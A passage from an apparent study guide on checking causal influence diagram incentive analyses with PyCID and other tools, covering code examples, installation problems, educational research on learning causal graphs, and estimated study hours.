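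| Instrumental control incentive | Prediction, Accuracy |

The last list includes the decision itself, which may surprise someone who has worked through the criteria by hand. In the recommender example, Fox and colleagues likewise report an instrumental control incentive on the posts the algorithm chooses. The decision is trivially on every path that starts from it, so a learner can ignore that entry.

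If PyCID's lists differ from the hand calculation, the list of response incentives is the most useful one to check first. If Gender appears there, the learner has probably typed an extra arrow. If Gender appears only in the learner's own answer, the learner probably forgot to delete the useless observation before looking for directed paths.

The command `cid.remove_edge("School", "Prediction")` makes the redesign from *Agent Incentives*, after which the list of response incentives should be empty.

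To check accuracy as well, a learner can add numbers to the original graph. These are the invented ones from the section on incentives, where 80% of one racial group attends school A and 80% of the other attends school B:

```python
places = ["A", "B"]
marks = ["high", "low"]

cid.add_cpds(
    Race=pycid.discrete_uniform(places),
    Gender=pycid.discrete_uniform(["f", "m"]),
    School=lambda Race: pycid.noisy_copy(
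        Race, probability=0.8, domain=places),
    Education=lambda School: School,
    Grade=lambda Education: pycid.noisy_copy(
        "high" if Education == "A" else "low",
        probability=0.7, domain=marks),
    Prediction=marks,
    Accuracy=lambda Prediction, Grade: int(Prediction == Grade),
)

best = cid.solve()
cid.add_cpds(best["Prediction"])
print(cid.expected_utility({}))
```

The result should be 0.7. Rebuilding the graph without the arrow from School to Prediction should give 0.5, and then adding an arrow from Race to Prediction should give 0.62.

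### Interventions and counterfactuals

PyCID distinguishes between observing a value and imposing it. In the small recommender from the first section, where a coin flip chooses the posts, the code is:

```python
rec = pycid.CausalBayesianNetwork(
    [("Posts", "Opinion"), ("Posts", "Clicks"),
     ("Opinion", "Clicks")])

rec.add_cpds(
    Posts=pycid.discrete_uniform(["political", "other"]),
    Opinion=lambda Posts: pycid.bernoulli(
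        0.25 if Posts == "political" else 0.0),
    Clicks=lambda Posts, Opinion: pycid.bernoulli(
        1.0 if Posts == "political" and Opinion == 1 else 0.2),
)

print(rec.expected_value(["Clicks"], {"Opinion": 1}))
print(rec.expected_value(["Clicks"], {},
                         intervention={"Opinion": 1}))
```

An opinion of 1 means polarised. The first line should give 1 and the second 0.6. If both lines give the same number, the learner has usually passed the opinion as an observation both times.

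PyCID has no direct way to answer counterfactual questions. Fox and colleagues planned to add structural causal models (SCMs), but the later release notes don't mention them. For small models, plain Python is enough. The following code computes the probability that a user who clicked on political posts would also have clicked on apolitical ones:

```python
from itertools import product

def clicks(political, impressionable, in_mood):
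    polarised = political and impressionable
    return in_mood or (political and polarised)

evidence = both = 0
for impressionable, in_mood in product([False, True], repeat=2):
    p = (0.25 if impressionable else 0.75) * (0.2 if in_mood else 0.8)
    if clicks(True, impressionable, in_mood):
        evidence += p
        if clicks(False, impressionable, in_mood):
            both += p

print(both / evidence)
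```

The answer is 0.5. The code follows the three steps of the hand calculation. It keeps only the kinds of user who fit the evidence, changes the posts, and reruns the same function with the same noise. Writing this once probably teaches more about counterfactuals than calling a library function.

### The inspection game in code

```python
game = pycid.MACID(
    [("Dev", "DevPay"), ("Aud", "DevPay"),
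     ("Dev", "AudPay"), ("Aud", "AudPay")],
    agent_decisions={1: ["Dev"], 2: ["Aud"]},
    agent_utilities={1: ["DevPay"], 2: ["AudPay"]},
)

dev_pay = {("comply", "inspect"): 0, ("comply", "skip"): 0,
           ("cheat", "inspect"): -3, ("cheat", "skip"): 1}
aud_pay = {("comply", "inspect"): -1, ("comply", "skip"): 0,
           ("cheat", "inspect"): -1, ("cheat", "skip"): -4}

game.add_cpds(
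    Dev=["comply", "cheat"],
    Aud=["inspect", "skip"],
    DevPay=lambda Dev, Aud: dev_pay[Dev, Aud],
    AudPay=lambda Dev, Aud: aud_pay[Dev, Aud],
)

print(game.get_ne("enumpure"))
(mixed,) = game.get_ne("enummixed")
game.add_cpds(*mixed)
print(game.expected_utility({}, agent=1))
print(game.expected_utility({}, agent=2))
```

The first search covers only policies without randomisation and should find nothing. The second should find one equilibrium, in which the developer cheats with probability 1/4 and the auditor inspects with probability 1/4. The expected payoffs should be 0 and −1. ("enummixed" is Gambit's name for its exhaustive search of two-player games. If PyCID rejects it, `help(pycid.MACID.get_ne)` shows which names it accepts.)

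This game is a poor test for the most common mistake, using the wrong player's payoffs to work out the probabilities. Both probabilities are 1/4, so a learner who makes it still gets the right numbers. If the penalty for cheating is changed from −3 to −9, the two probabilities differ, because the auditor should then inspect with probability 1/10 while the developer still cheats with probability 1/4.

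A learner can then model an auditor who commits to an inspection rate, but must give the auditor a short list of rates because PyCID needs finite choices. With rates of 0, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 1, there are two subgame perfect equilibria without randomisation. In one, the developer complies at 0.25 and the auditor chooses that rate. In the other, the developer cheats at 0.25, where it is indifferent between cheating and complying, so the auditor chooses 0.3. The second equilibrium exists only because the list has no rate between 0.25 and 0.3. The code would solve the game on the list correctly, but this equilibrium wouldn't apply to the original problem, in which the auditor can choose any rate.

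Fox and colleagues give a better first exercise in subgame perfection. Two autonomous taxis stop at either an expensive hotel or a cheap one, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped. Each cell gives the first taxi's payoff, then the second's:

| | Second at expensive hotel | Second at cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| First at expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First at cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

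PyCID finds three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomises. In one of them, the second taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, so the first goes to the cheap one and gets 3. But if the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would do better at the cheap one, so its threat to go to the expensive hotel regardless isn't credible. The search for subgame perfect equilibria returns only the policies in which the second taxi goes to whichever hotel the first did not. The first taxi then goes to the expensive hotel and gets 5. A learner can find all three equilibria by hand by checking the second taxi's four possible policies.

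### Code that no longer runs

The 2021 paper describes version 0.2.6, and two later changes broke its examples. The examples use lower-case names for a node's parents, as in `lambda a, p: int(a == p)` for parents called A and P. Since version 0.7, the names must match exactly, so the function becomes `lambda A, P: int(A == P)`. Version 0.8 replaced `get_all_pure_ne`, `get_all_pure_ne_in_sg` and `get_all_pure_spe` with `get_ne`, `get_ne_in_sg` and `get_spe`, each called with the argument "enumpure". The code for the paper's two games also uses NumPy without importing it.

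Installation is a bigger problem, because PyCID 0.8.2 almost certainly fails with a current version of pgmpy. PyCID's main class inherited from pgmpy's `BayesianModel` in 2021 and later from `BayesianNetwork`. pgmpy's developers removed both classes in version 1.0.0, according to the changelog in Safety CLI's *Pgmpy*. That version came out in March 2025, and Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, shows no change to PyCID's code between September 2023 and August 2025.

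Even before that, in about mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests* listed an open issue titled "Cannot install pycid thru pip."

The best workaround is probably a separate environment with software from around the time of the last release. The newest pgmpy before PyCID 0.8.2 was 0.1.23, from June 2023, going by the dates in piwheels' *pgmpy*. pgmpy added support for Python 3.11 only in the following version, and the developers uploaded PyCID 0.8.2 from Python 3.9. NetworkX, the graph library that PyCID also uses, needs a limit too, because pgmpy was incompatible with NetworkX 3.2 until version 0.1.25. This suggests the following commands:

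```
conda create -n pycid python=3.9
conda activate pycid
python -m pip install "pycid==0.8.2" "pgmpy==0.1.23" "networkx<3.2" "numpy<2"
```

These versions are based on release dates and changelogs, and the installation is untested. If pip reports that PyCID requires a different pgmpy version, the learner can remove the pgmpy entry so that pip installs a compatible one. Gambit's Python package may also need an older release. The Colab notebooks use the same packages, so they could fail for the same reasons.

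To run the 2021 examples as printed, readers can install PyCID 0.2.8, which the Causal Incentives project suggests for old code. Safety CLI's *Pycid* shows that this version requires pgmpy 0.1.13, because later pgmpy versions caused bugs. PyCID 0.2.8 can list incentives, but its equilibrium methods don't cover randomised policies, so it can't solve the inspection game.

### The same checks without PyCID

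An hour is probably enough to spend on installation. After that, a learner can apply the incentive criteria with a recent version of NetworkX, which includes a d-separation test. This code finds response incentives:

```python
import networkx as nx

def is_requisite(graph, decision, utilities, node):
    known = (set(graph.predecessors(decision)) | {decision}) - {node}
    targets = set(utilities) & nx.descendants(graph, decision)
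    return not nx.is_d_separator(graph, {node}, targets, known)

def response_incentives(graph, decision, utilities):
    reduced = graph.copy()
    for node in list(graph.predecessors(decision)):
        if not is_requisite(graph, decision, utilities, node):
            reduced.remove_edge(node, decision)
    return nx.ancestors(reduced, decision)
```

With the seven grade prediction arrows in an `nx.DiGraph`, the result should be Race and School. The first function tests whether an observation is useless, and the second deletes the useless arrows and looks for directed paths. The other three criteria take a few more lines each, and writing them is a good exercise because it requires knowing the definitions.

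Gambit can solve the inspection game directly from its payoff table:

```python
import numpy as np
import pygambit as gbt

dev = np.array([(0, 0), (-3, 1)])
aud = np.array([(-1, 0), (-1, -4)])
game = gbt.Game.from_arrays(dev, aud)
print(gbt.nash.enummixed_solve(game).equilibria)
```

The rows are comply and cheat, and the columns are inspect and skip. The answer should be probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 for the developer, and 1/4 and 3/4 for the auditor. This takes less typing than the PyCID version, but it leaves out the graph.

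### PyCID's limits

The incentive functions handle only diagrams with a single decision. Fox and colleagues planned to extend them to several decisions and several agents, but the release notes show progress only on equilibria. Sebastian Benthall, who is now developing scikit-agent, contributed to PyCID and asked for a value-of-information test for games. His request was still open around mid-2024.

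PyCID can also calculate the value of information and the value of control once the learner supplies numbers. It can't calculate the size of response incentives or instrumental control incentives, because their definitions involve counterfactuals. A learner who wants to know whether a particular recommender would gain by changing users' opinions has to compute the nested counterfactual separately.

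The same list included two other open problems. One user found that PyCID didn't calculate a Nash equilibrium for a game in which players remember everything, and one of the developers found that the function for generating random diagrams sometimes never finishes. Nobody appears to be working on either problem. OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated checker of open-source projects, gave PyCID 0 out of 10 for maintenance in an August 2025 result reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, because the project had no commits or issue activity for 90 days.

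### Tools for other jobs

For Bayesian networks, people actively maintain two good alternatives:

| Tool | Latest known version | Signs of activity |
|---|---|---|
| PyCID | 0.8.2, September 2023 | 41 downloads in a month of 2025 |
| pgmpy | 1.1.2, April 2026 | About 157,000 downloads in a month of 2025 |
| pyAgrum | 3.1.0, documented by August 2026 | 11 releases from October 2024 to October 2025 |

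The download figures come from Ecosyste.ms and Ecosyste.ms' *pgmpy*, and the count of pyAgrum releases from piwheels' *pyAgrum*.

pgmpy can compute the effects of interventions, and its developers list counterfactuals too. Ankan and Textor (2024) explain that they wrote it in pure Python so that people could read and extend it. Since version 1.0.0 it has also had a class for linear models with normally distributed noise, which suits the *Primer*'s exam-score example better than PyCID's tables do. It is a good choice for the first two fluency tasks, but it doesn't offer decision or utility nodes.

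pyAgrum does. pyAgrum's *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS* covers both ordinary influence diagrams and the kind in which an agent can forget what it saw earlier. A learner can use it to check the founding example on a current version of Python. It can also reverse an arrow in a Bayesian network, which is a quick way to see that the market and survey arrow can point either way without changing the joint distribution.

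pyAgrum's *Tutorials and notebooks* includes eleven worked examples from *The Book of Why*, most of them labelled with the page they come from. They cover the back-door criterion, the Monty Hall problem and a counterfactual about education and salary, among others. These notebooks make Pearl and Mackenzie's book considerably more useful to a reader who likes to compute things. However, pyAgrum's contents don't list the four incentive criteria or any methods for games.

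DAGitty is a free tool for drawing causal graphs in a web browser. It highlights open paths and lists the independences a graph implies, along with sets of variables an analyst could adjust for. It is the quickest way to check answers on d-separation, because the learner can draw a graph with the mouse and mark a variable as known. According to Safety CLI, pgmpy 1.0.0 has an option to load a DAGitty model, so a learner can draw a graph first and add numbers later in pgmpy.

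DoWhy, the library that Ness's book uses, estimates causal effects from data. The user supplies a causal graph, and DoWhy checks whether the effect is identifiable, estimates it, and runs tests that could show the estimate is wrong. Learners can put off learning DoWhy until they have logs from a real system.

For games, Gambit is the better tool for the fluency test because it solves games given as a table or tree. Its documentation recommends installing the Python package in a virtual environment. OpenSpiel, from DeepMind, is a collection of games and learning algorithms for training agents to play. It suits a researcher who has found an equilibrium and wants to see whether learning agents reach it.

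The Causal Incentives Working Group also provides a LaTeX package for drawing diagrams in the style of its papers. The package does not analyze the diagrams, so it is useful for writing up results but not for checking them.

### What software teaches and hides

Code is most useful when a learner changes the graph. For example, if the learner deletes the seven arrows in the grade prediction graph one at a time, the response incentive on race disappears in every case except when the deleted arrow is the one from gender to the prediction. Some of these results are surprising. Deleting the arrow from education to grades, for instance, makes the school useless for predicting grades, so the best model no longer needs to respond to it.

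Adding arrows is just as instructive. The original graph has no response incentive on gender, but adding an arrow from gender to any other variable creates one. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the assumption that gender affects only the model's input. A learner working by hand would probably test one or two such changes, while a loop can test them all in a second.

In the recommender example, Fox and colleagues enter the redesign that rewards predicted clicks, and PyCID no longer reports an incentive to control the user's opinions. But if the learner adds one arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks, the incentive comes back. Kenton and colleagues' objection, described in the first section, is about whether the predictions are independent of how users react to what they see. PyCID can show that the incentive depends on this, but it can't determine whether the predictions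 are independent.

Software can also make results easy to misread. After testing the Prisoner's Dilemma for strategic relevance, Fox and colleagues, who developed PyCID, write that each prisoner would be better off knowing the other's policy first. That isn't true with their payoffs. A prisoner who confesses gets 0 instead of −1 if the other stays silent, and −2 instead of −3 if the other confesses, so confessing is always better. The test returns "True" because the other prisoner's policy would matter under some payoffs on that graph. A beginner who has seen only the test's output could make the same mistake.

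The solution is to supply numbers as well as a graph. For the survey in the founding example, the PyCID function that calculates the value of information should give 1.25 with the original payoffs and 0 with the smaller loss in a poor market.

Software such as PyCID can list every incentive in a graph even if the user doesn't know the criteria for identifying them. Researchers who already understand the criteria can rely on it, but learners who do so get no practice in applying them. A learner should solve the graph by hand before running any code.

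PyCID's random diagrams help here, because the papers on incentives have no exercises with solutions. This code draws a new one:

```python
exercise = pycid.random_cid(
    number_of_nodes=8,
    number_of_decisions=1,
    number_of_utilities=1,
    add_cpds=False,
    edge_density=0.4,
    max_in_degree=5,
    max_resampling_attempts=100,
)
exercise.draw()
```

The learner applies the four criteria on paper, then compares the answers with PyCID's lists. Ten of these graphs would provide more practice than all the examples in the group's papers. But they won't help anyone learn to turn a description into a graph, because random nodes don't stand for anything.

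### Fluency tasks covered

The ratings are judgements of what each tool can check once the learner has an answer.

| Task | PyCID | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read independences | Yes | DAGitty, NetworkX and pyAgrum |
| 2. Compute interventions and counterfactuals | Interventions only | pgmpy and pyAgrum for both, or plain Python for small models |
| 3. Turn a training setup into a CID | Tests the consequences of a graph, but not whether it is right | The same |
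| 4. Apply the four criteria | Yes, for one decision | A short NetworkX script |
| 5. Solve a small game and draw it as a MAID | Yes | Gambit for the equilibria, the LaTeX package for the drawing |
| 6. Check the results in code | Yes, if it installs | A combination of the tools above |

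## Evidence on how quickly people learn this material

Nobody seems to have tested which route to the six fluency tasks is fastest. The closest studies cover school and university courses on causal graphs, and mostly measured exam results or relied on teachers' impressions. They are more useful for planning study time than for estimating how much is needed, so the estimates at the end of this section come mainly from page counts and stated course times.

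### Exercises and reading

The largest comparison is *Replacing Lecture with Web-Based Course Materials*, by Scheines, Leinhardt and colleagues. In 2000 and 2001, more than 650 students at two American universities took a semester course on causal and statistical reasoning. Some went to lectures, while the others worked through 17 online modules with simulations and short comprehension questions, and weren't allowed to attend the lectures. Both groups had weekly discussion classes and sat the same exams.

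In the first year, students who wanted the online version entered a lottery that gave it to two-thirds of them. The winners did slightly better than the losers in one term and slightly worse in the next, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the second year, students chose which version to take. In the two classes with usable records, online students scored four to five percentage points higher on the final exam, after adjustment for their scores on a test taken at the start. The University of Pittsburgh figure is also adjusted for attendance at discussion classes. Both differences narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

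Online students also skipped more discussion classes, which seems to have lowered their marks. For the Pittsburgh class, Scheines and colleagues drew a causal graph with two paths from online study to the exam. The direct path added 5.3 marks. On the indirect path, online study lowered attendance by 10.2 percentage points, and each point of attendance was worth 0.23 marks, so students lost 2.4 marks. The total effect was a gain of 2.9 marks. This is mediation analysis, as in the *Primer*. The estimates could be wrong if keen students both attend more and score higher, because the graph leaves out that common cause.

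The optional comprehension questions matter more to someone studying alone. Among 52 online students with complete records, attempting these questions was by far the best predictor of success, even after adjusting for scores on the starting test. The average student attempted only half of them. Students who printed the modules to read on paper attempted fewer and did worse on the quizzes and the exam. Diligence might explain part of this, since students chose whether to answer the questions. Still, these results are a good reason to worry about a study plan that consists mostly of reading.

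Educational psychologists have repeatedly found, however, that novices in subjects such as algebra learn more efficiently by studying worked solutions than by struggling through the same problems unaided, and that this advantage shrinks as they gain skill. For the incentive criteria, that suggests reading the grade prediction example closely, reproducing it with the answers covered, and only then trying PyCID's random graphs.

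Practising on graphs whose nodes are just letters may also help. Mason (2012), in *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, gave people causal models as either text or diagrams, with either abstract or realistic variables. In the first of four studies, people given abstract diagrams did better on most tasks than the other groups, which did about equally well. Perhaps people who see realistic names reason from what they know about the world instead of from the arrows. But Mason tested how well people reason with a model in front of them, which may differ from how well they learn.

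### What students find hard

In *Teaching the Normative Theory of Causal Reasoning*, Scheines, Easterday and Danks describe a pilot with 15 students who had studied causal graphs, interventions and d-separation for about a month in a university seminar. The students then had to identify hidden causal graphs using as few simulated experiments as possible.

In the easiest task, students had to work out whether X affected Z only through Y or also directly. All 15 found the right graph with one experiment, and none chose the experiment that couldn't distinguish the two graphs. In a harder task with 18 possible graphs, 11 of the 15 succeeded. The researchers suspected that students were better at working out which variables were connected than which way the arrows pointed. They don't consider the results rigorous, because there was no untrained comparison group and some students may have talked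 to each other. Still, the results suggest that a month of part-time study is enough for most students to use simple graphs sensibly.

In the same paper, the researchers wrote that after teaching hundreds of students over almost a decade, they thought the hardest thing to teach was how to get from a messy situation to a sensible set of variables. This remark is probably more useful than the pilot, which gave students the variables. The third fluency task requires this skill, because learners read a description of a training setup and have to choose the nodes before drawing any arrows. Like the pilot, most of the books and papers supply the variables, so learners should expect to need more time for this task than the amount written about it suggests.

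Forney and Mueller report on two 15-week courses of their own: a high-school course on causality that followed the outline of the *Primer*, and a university course that combined causality with reinforcement learning. They say their evidence is anecdotal and that other researchers would have to test their impressions.

Their students enjoyed d-separation, treating it as a set of puzzles, and liked having a story for each three-node pattern. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Mason's result, because a story may help someone remember the rule for a collider even though a graph of letters makes it easier to apply. Simpson's paradox surprised the students and led to good discussions. They had more trouble with unmeasured common causes, and those new to modelling found it difficult to build a whole causal model.

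Counterfactual notation was another frequent source of confusion. Forney and Mueller found it better to begin with a question in plain English about a model with almost no randomness. In their example, an automated medical assistant gives two treatments to every patient with a certain symptom, and either treatment is enough for recovery. Would a patient who received both have recovered without the first? Yes, because the assistant would still have given the second. Only after working this out do students see it written as

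$$P(R_{X=0} = 1 \mid X = 1) = 1,$$

where R is recovery and X is the first treatment. The subscript describes the imagined case and the condition describes what really happened.

In the university course, Forney and Mueller first taught causality before reinforcement learning, and students struggled to appreciate the causal tools without an application in mind. Later classes learned reinforcement learning first and did better. This is some evidence for studying an incentive problem early, though the later classes may also have benefited from teachers who had taught the course before. This report is written for readers who already know reinforcement learning, so they have the application that the first class lacked.

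### Learning with an AI assistant

Learners can ask a language model to explain a definition, solve an exercise or mark an answer. Trials of this kind of help have had mixed results, and none of the trials described here covered causal graphs or game theory.

The study closest to the sixth fluency task is a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower (0.74 standard deviations) on a later test without it, and they didn't finish the learning task significantly faster. The developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

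*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this experiment with several others:

- Fan and colleagues (2025) gave some of 117 participants ChatGPT for an essay task. Their essays improved significantly, but there was no detectable difference in what they learned or in how well they could apply it elsewhere. They also monitored their own work less.
- Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 people under supervision and found a benefit. Access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later.
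- In a group of trials from 2026 with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations.

These studies used different tasks, people and assistants, any of which could explain why their results differ. But how people used the assistant also seems to be important. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations of concepts, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin's recordings showed a similar pattern.

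The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the average effects, because the researchers randomly assigned who got an assistant but participants chose how to use it. People who ask for explanations may be more interested in the subject and might have learned more anyway.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, had participants work alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This comparison has a similar limitation, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Participants also did systematically better with AI than they did afterwards without it. A learner who can apply the incentive criteria with an AI assistant should therefore repeat the task without it before counting the skill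 as learned.

On this evidence, the sensible approach is to attempt a problem first, ask for a hint or an explanation when stuck, and then solve a similar problem unaided. An assistant can also write new exercises. For example, it can describe a training setup in a paragraph, let the learner draw the graph, and then argue against individual arrows. The learner has to answer these objections, even though some may be mistaken.

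### Checking answers with a language model

Learners also need to know whether they can trust an AI model's answers to causal questions. Researchers have built several benchmarks for this, including *CausalDS* (2026), which tests data-science agents. Some measure a different skill from the fluency tasks. For example, *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) uses the Corr2Cause benchmark, which requires using d-separation in reverse. The model has to work out which causal graphs are possible from the independences, whereas the first fluency task gives the learner the graph.

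A learner can't tell from a model's average score, even an excellent one, whether a particular answer is right. Current models may well solve most small problems correctly, but a short program can give an exact answer to a question about a known graph. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) points out that an algorithm can find valid adjustment sets directly once the graph is available.

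The same paper shows why asking a model several times and taking the most common answer can be a poor check. Suppose a user's interest in politics affects their browsing history, which determines the posts they see. Interest also affects clicks directly, and posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinion. To estimate the effect of posts on clicks, an analyst can adjust for interest, history or both, but not for interest and opinion, because opinion is an effect of the posts.

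Suppose a model answers this question ten times, giving each of the three correct sets twice and the wrong set four times. Six of the ten answers are correct, but the most common one is wrong. Testing each proposed set against the graph avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on how the correct answers are divided.

Automatic graders can be wrong too. The researchers replaced the grader released with an earlier benchmark because it didn't enforce the rule against adjusting for variables that the treatment affects.

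The graph tools and short scripts from the previous section are therefore better checks than a language model's answer. A language model can write these scripts, but the learner should still confirm that each function takes the right inputs, because a program that runs without errors can encode the wrong graph.

### Estimated hours for four routes

The table below gives estimates for reaching all six fluency tasks. The first two routes begin with books, either whole or in selected chapters. The third begins with the incentive tutorials and PyCID, and the learner fills gaps as they appear. The fourth begins with the Cooperative AI Foundation's course. Nobody has timed learners on any of these routes, so the estimates depend on the following assumptions:

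- **Reading speed.** A textbook page has 400 words. A fast learner reads 100 words a minute, or a page in four minutes, and a slow one takes eight. Textbook exercises take as long as the reading.
- **Full textbooks.** The learner reads all of the *Primer* (126 pages), Jensen and Nielsen's textbook (447) and Osborne and Rubinstein's (352).
- **Selected chapters.** The learner reads 65 pages of the *Primer* and 23 pages of Koller and Friedman on decisions, then does four weeks of the online game theory course. Those weeks take about 13 hours based on Coursera's estimate, and a slow learner takes twice as long.
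- **Papers.** Everyone reads *Agent Incentives* and the recommended parts of the 2021 and 2023 papers on games. These come to about 27 dense pages, at 10 to 20 minutes each.
- **Software.** Everyone spends an hour on installation and one to two hours on each of PyCID's four notebooks, including the suggested examples.
- **Final practice.** Everyone applies the criteria to ten random graphs, at 15 to 30 minutes each, and draws causal influence diagrams for five training setups, at one to two hours each.
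- **Tutorials first.** The learner reads the papers twice, before and after filling gaps, and turns out to need between half and all of the background in the selected chapters.
- **Facilitated course.** The course takes 36 to 44 hours. Because it doesn't teach causal graphs or how to calculate an equilibrium, the learner then follows the selected-chapters route.

| Estimated hours | Full textbooks | Selected chapters | Tutorials first | Facilitated course |
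|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitated course | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36–44 |
| Causality and decisions | 76–153 | 12–23 | 6–23 | 12–23 |
| Game theory | 47–94 | 13–26 | 6.5–26 | 13–26 |
| Papers | 4.5–9 | 4.5–9 | 9–18 | 4.5–9 |
| Software | 5–9 | 5–9 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Final practice | 7.5–15 | 7.5–15 | 7.5–15 | 7.5–15 |
| **Total, to the nearest five** | **140–280** | **40–80** | **35–90** | **80–125** |

Even a slow reader of selected chapters would finish well before a fast reader of the three full textbooks, so the assumptions alone can't explain the difference. Reading all of Koller and Friedman's book instead of Jensen and Nielsen's would add 784 pages, or more than 100 hours with exercises.

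It is too close to tell this way whether reading selected chapters or starting with the tutorials is faster. Starting with the tutorials adds 4.5 to 9 hours of rereading, so it is faster only if the learner can then skip more than about a fifth of the background. Someone who remembers Bayesian networks from a university course can probably skip that much, but someone new to both subjects is less likely to, because the selected chapters already leave out most of what the fluency test doesn't need.

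The estimates for causality may be too low. Forney and Mueller spent seven weeks of their university course on it, with students who already knew probability and some AI. Assuming three class hours a week, that is 21 hours before homework. The 17 online modules that Scheines and colleagues tested each covered as much as one or two 90-minute lectures, which adds up to about 25 to 51 hours. Both courses taught topics that an incentive analyst can postpone, such as learning a graph from data, but needing 30 hours for this part isn't a sign that something has gone wrong.

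The facilitated course looks slow because most of its time goes to other subjects. Its weekly discussions could still be valuable to someone who would otherwise give up or never have their reasoning challenged. In the Pittsburgh class, each discussion session a student attended was associated with a final exam score nearly two percentage points higher. Learners on the other routes could get some of the same benefit by defending a graph to a colleague for an hour a week.
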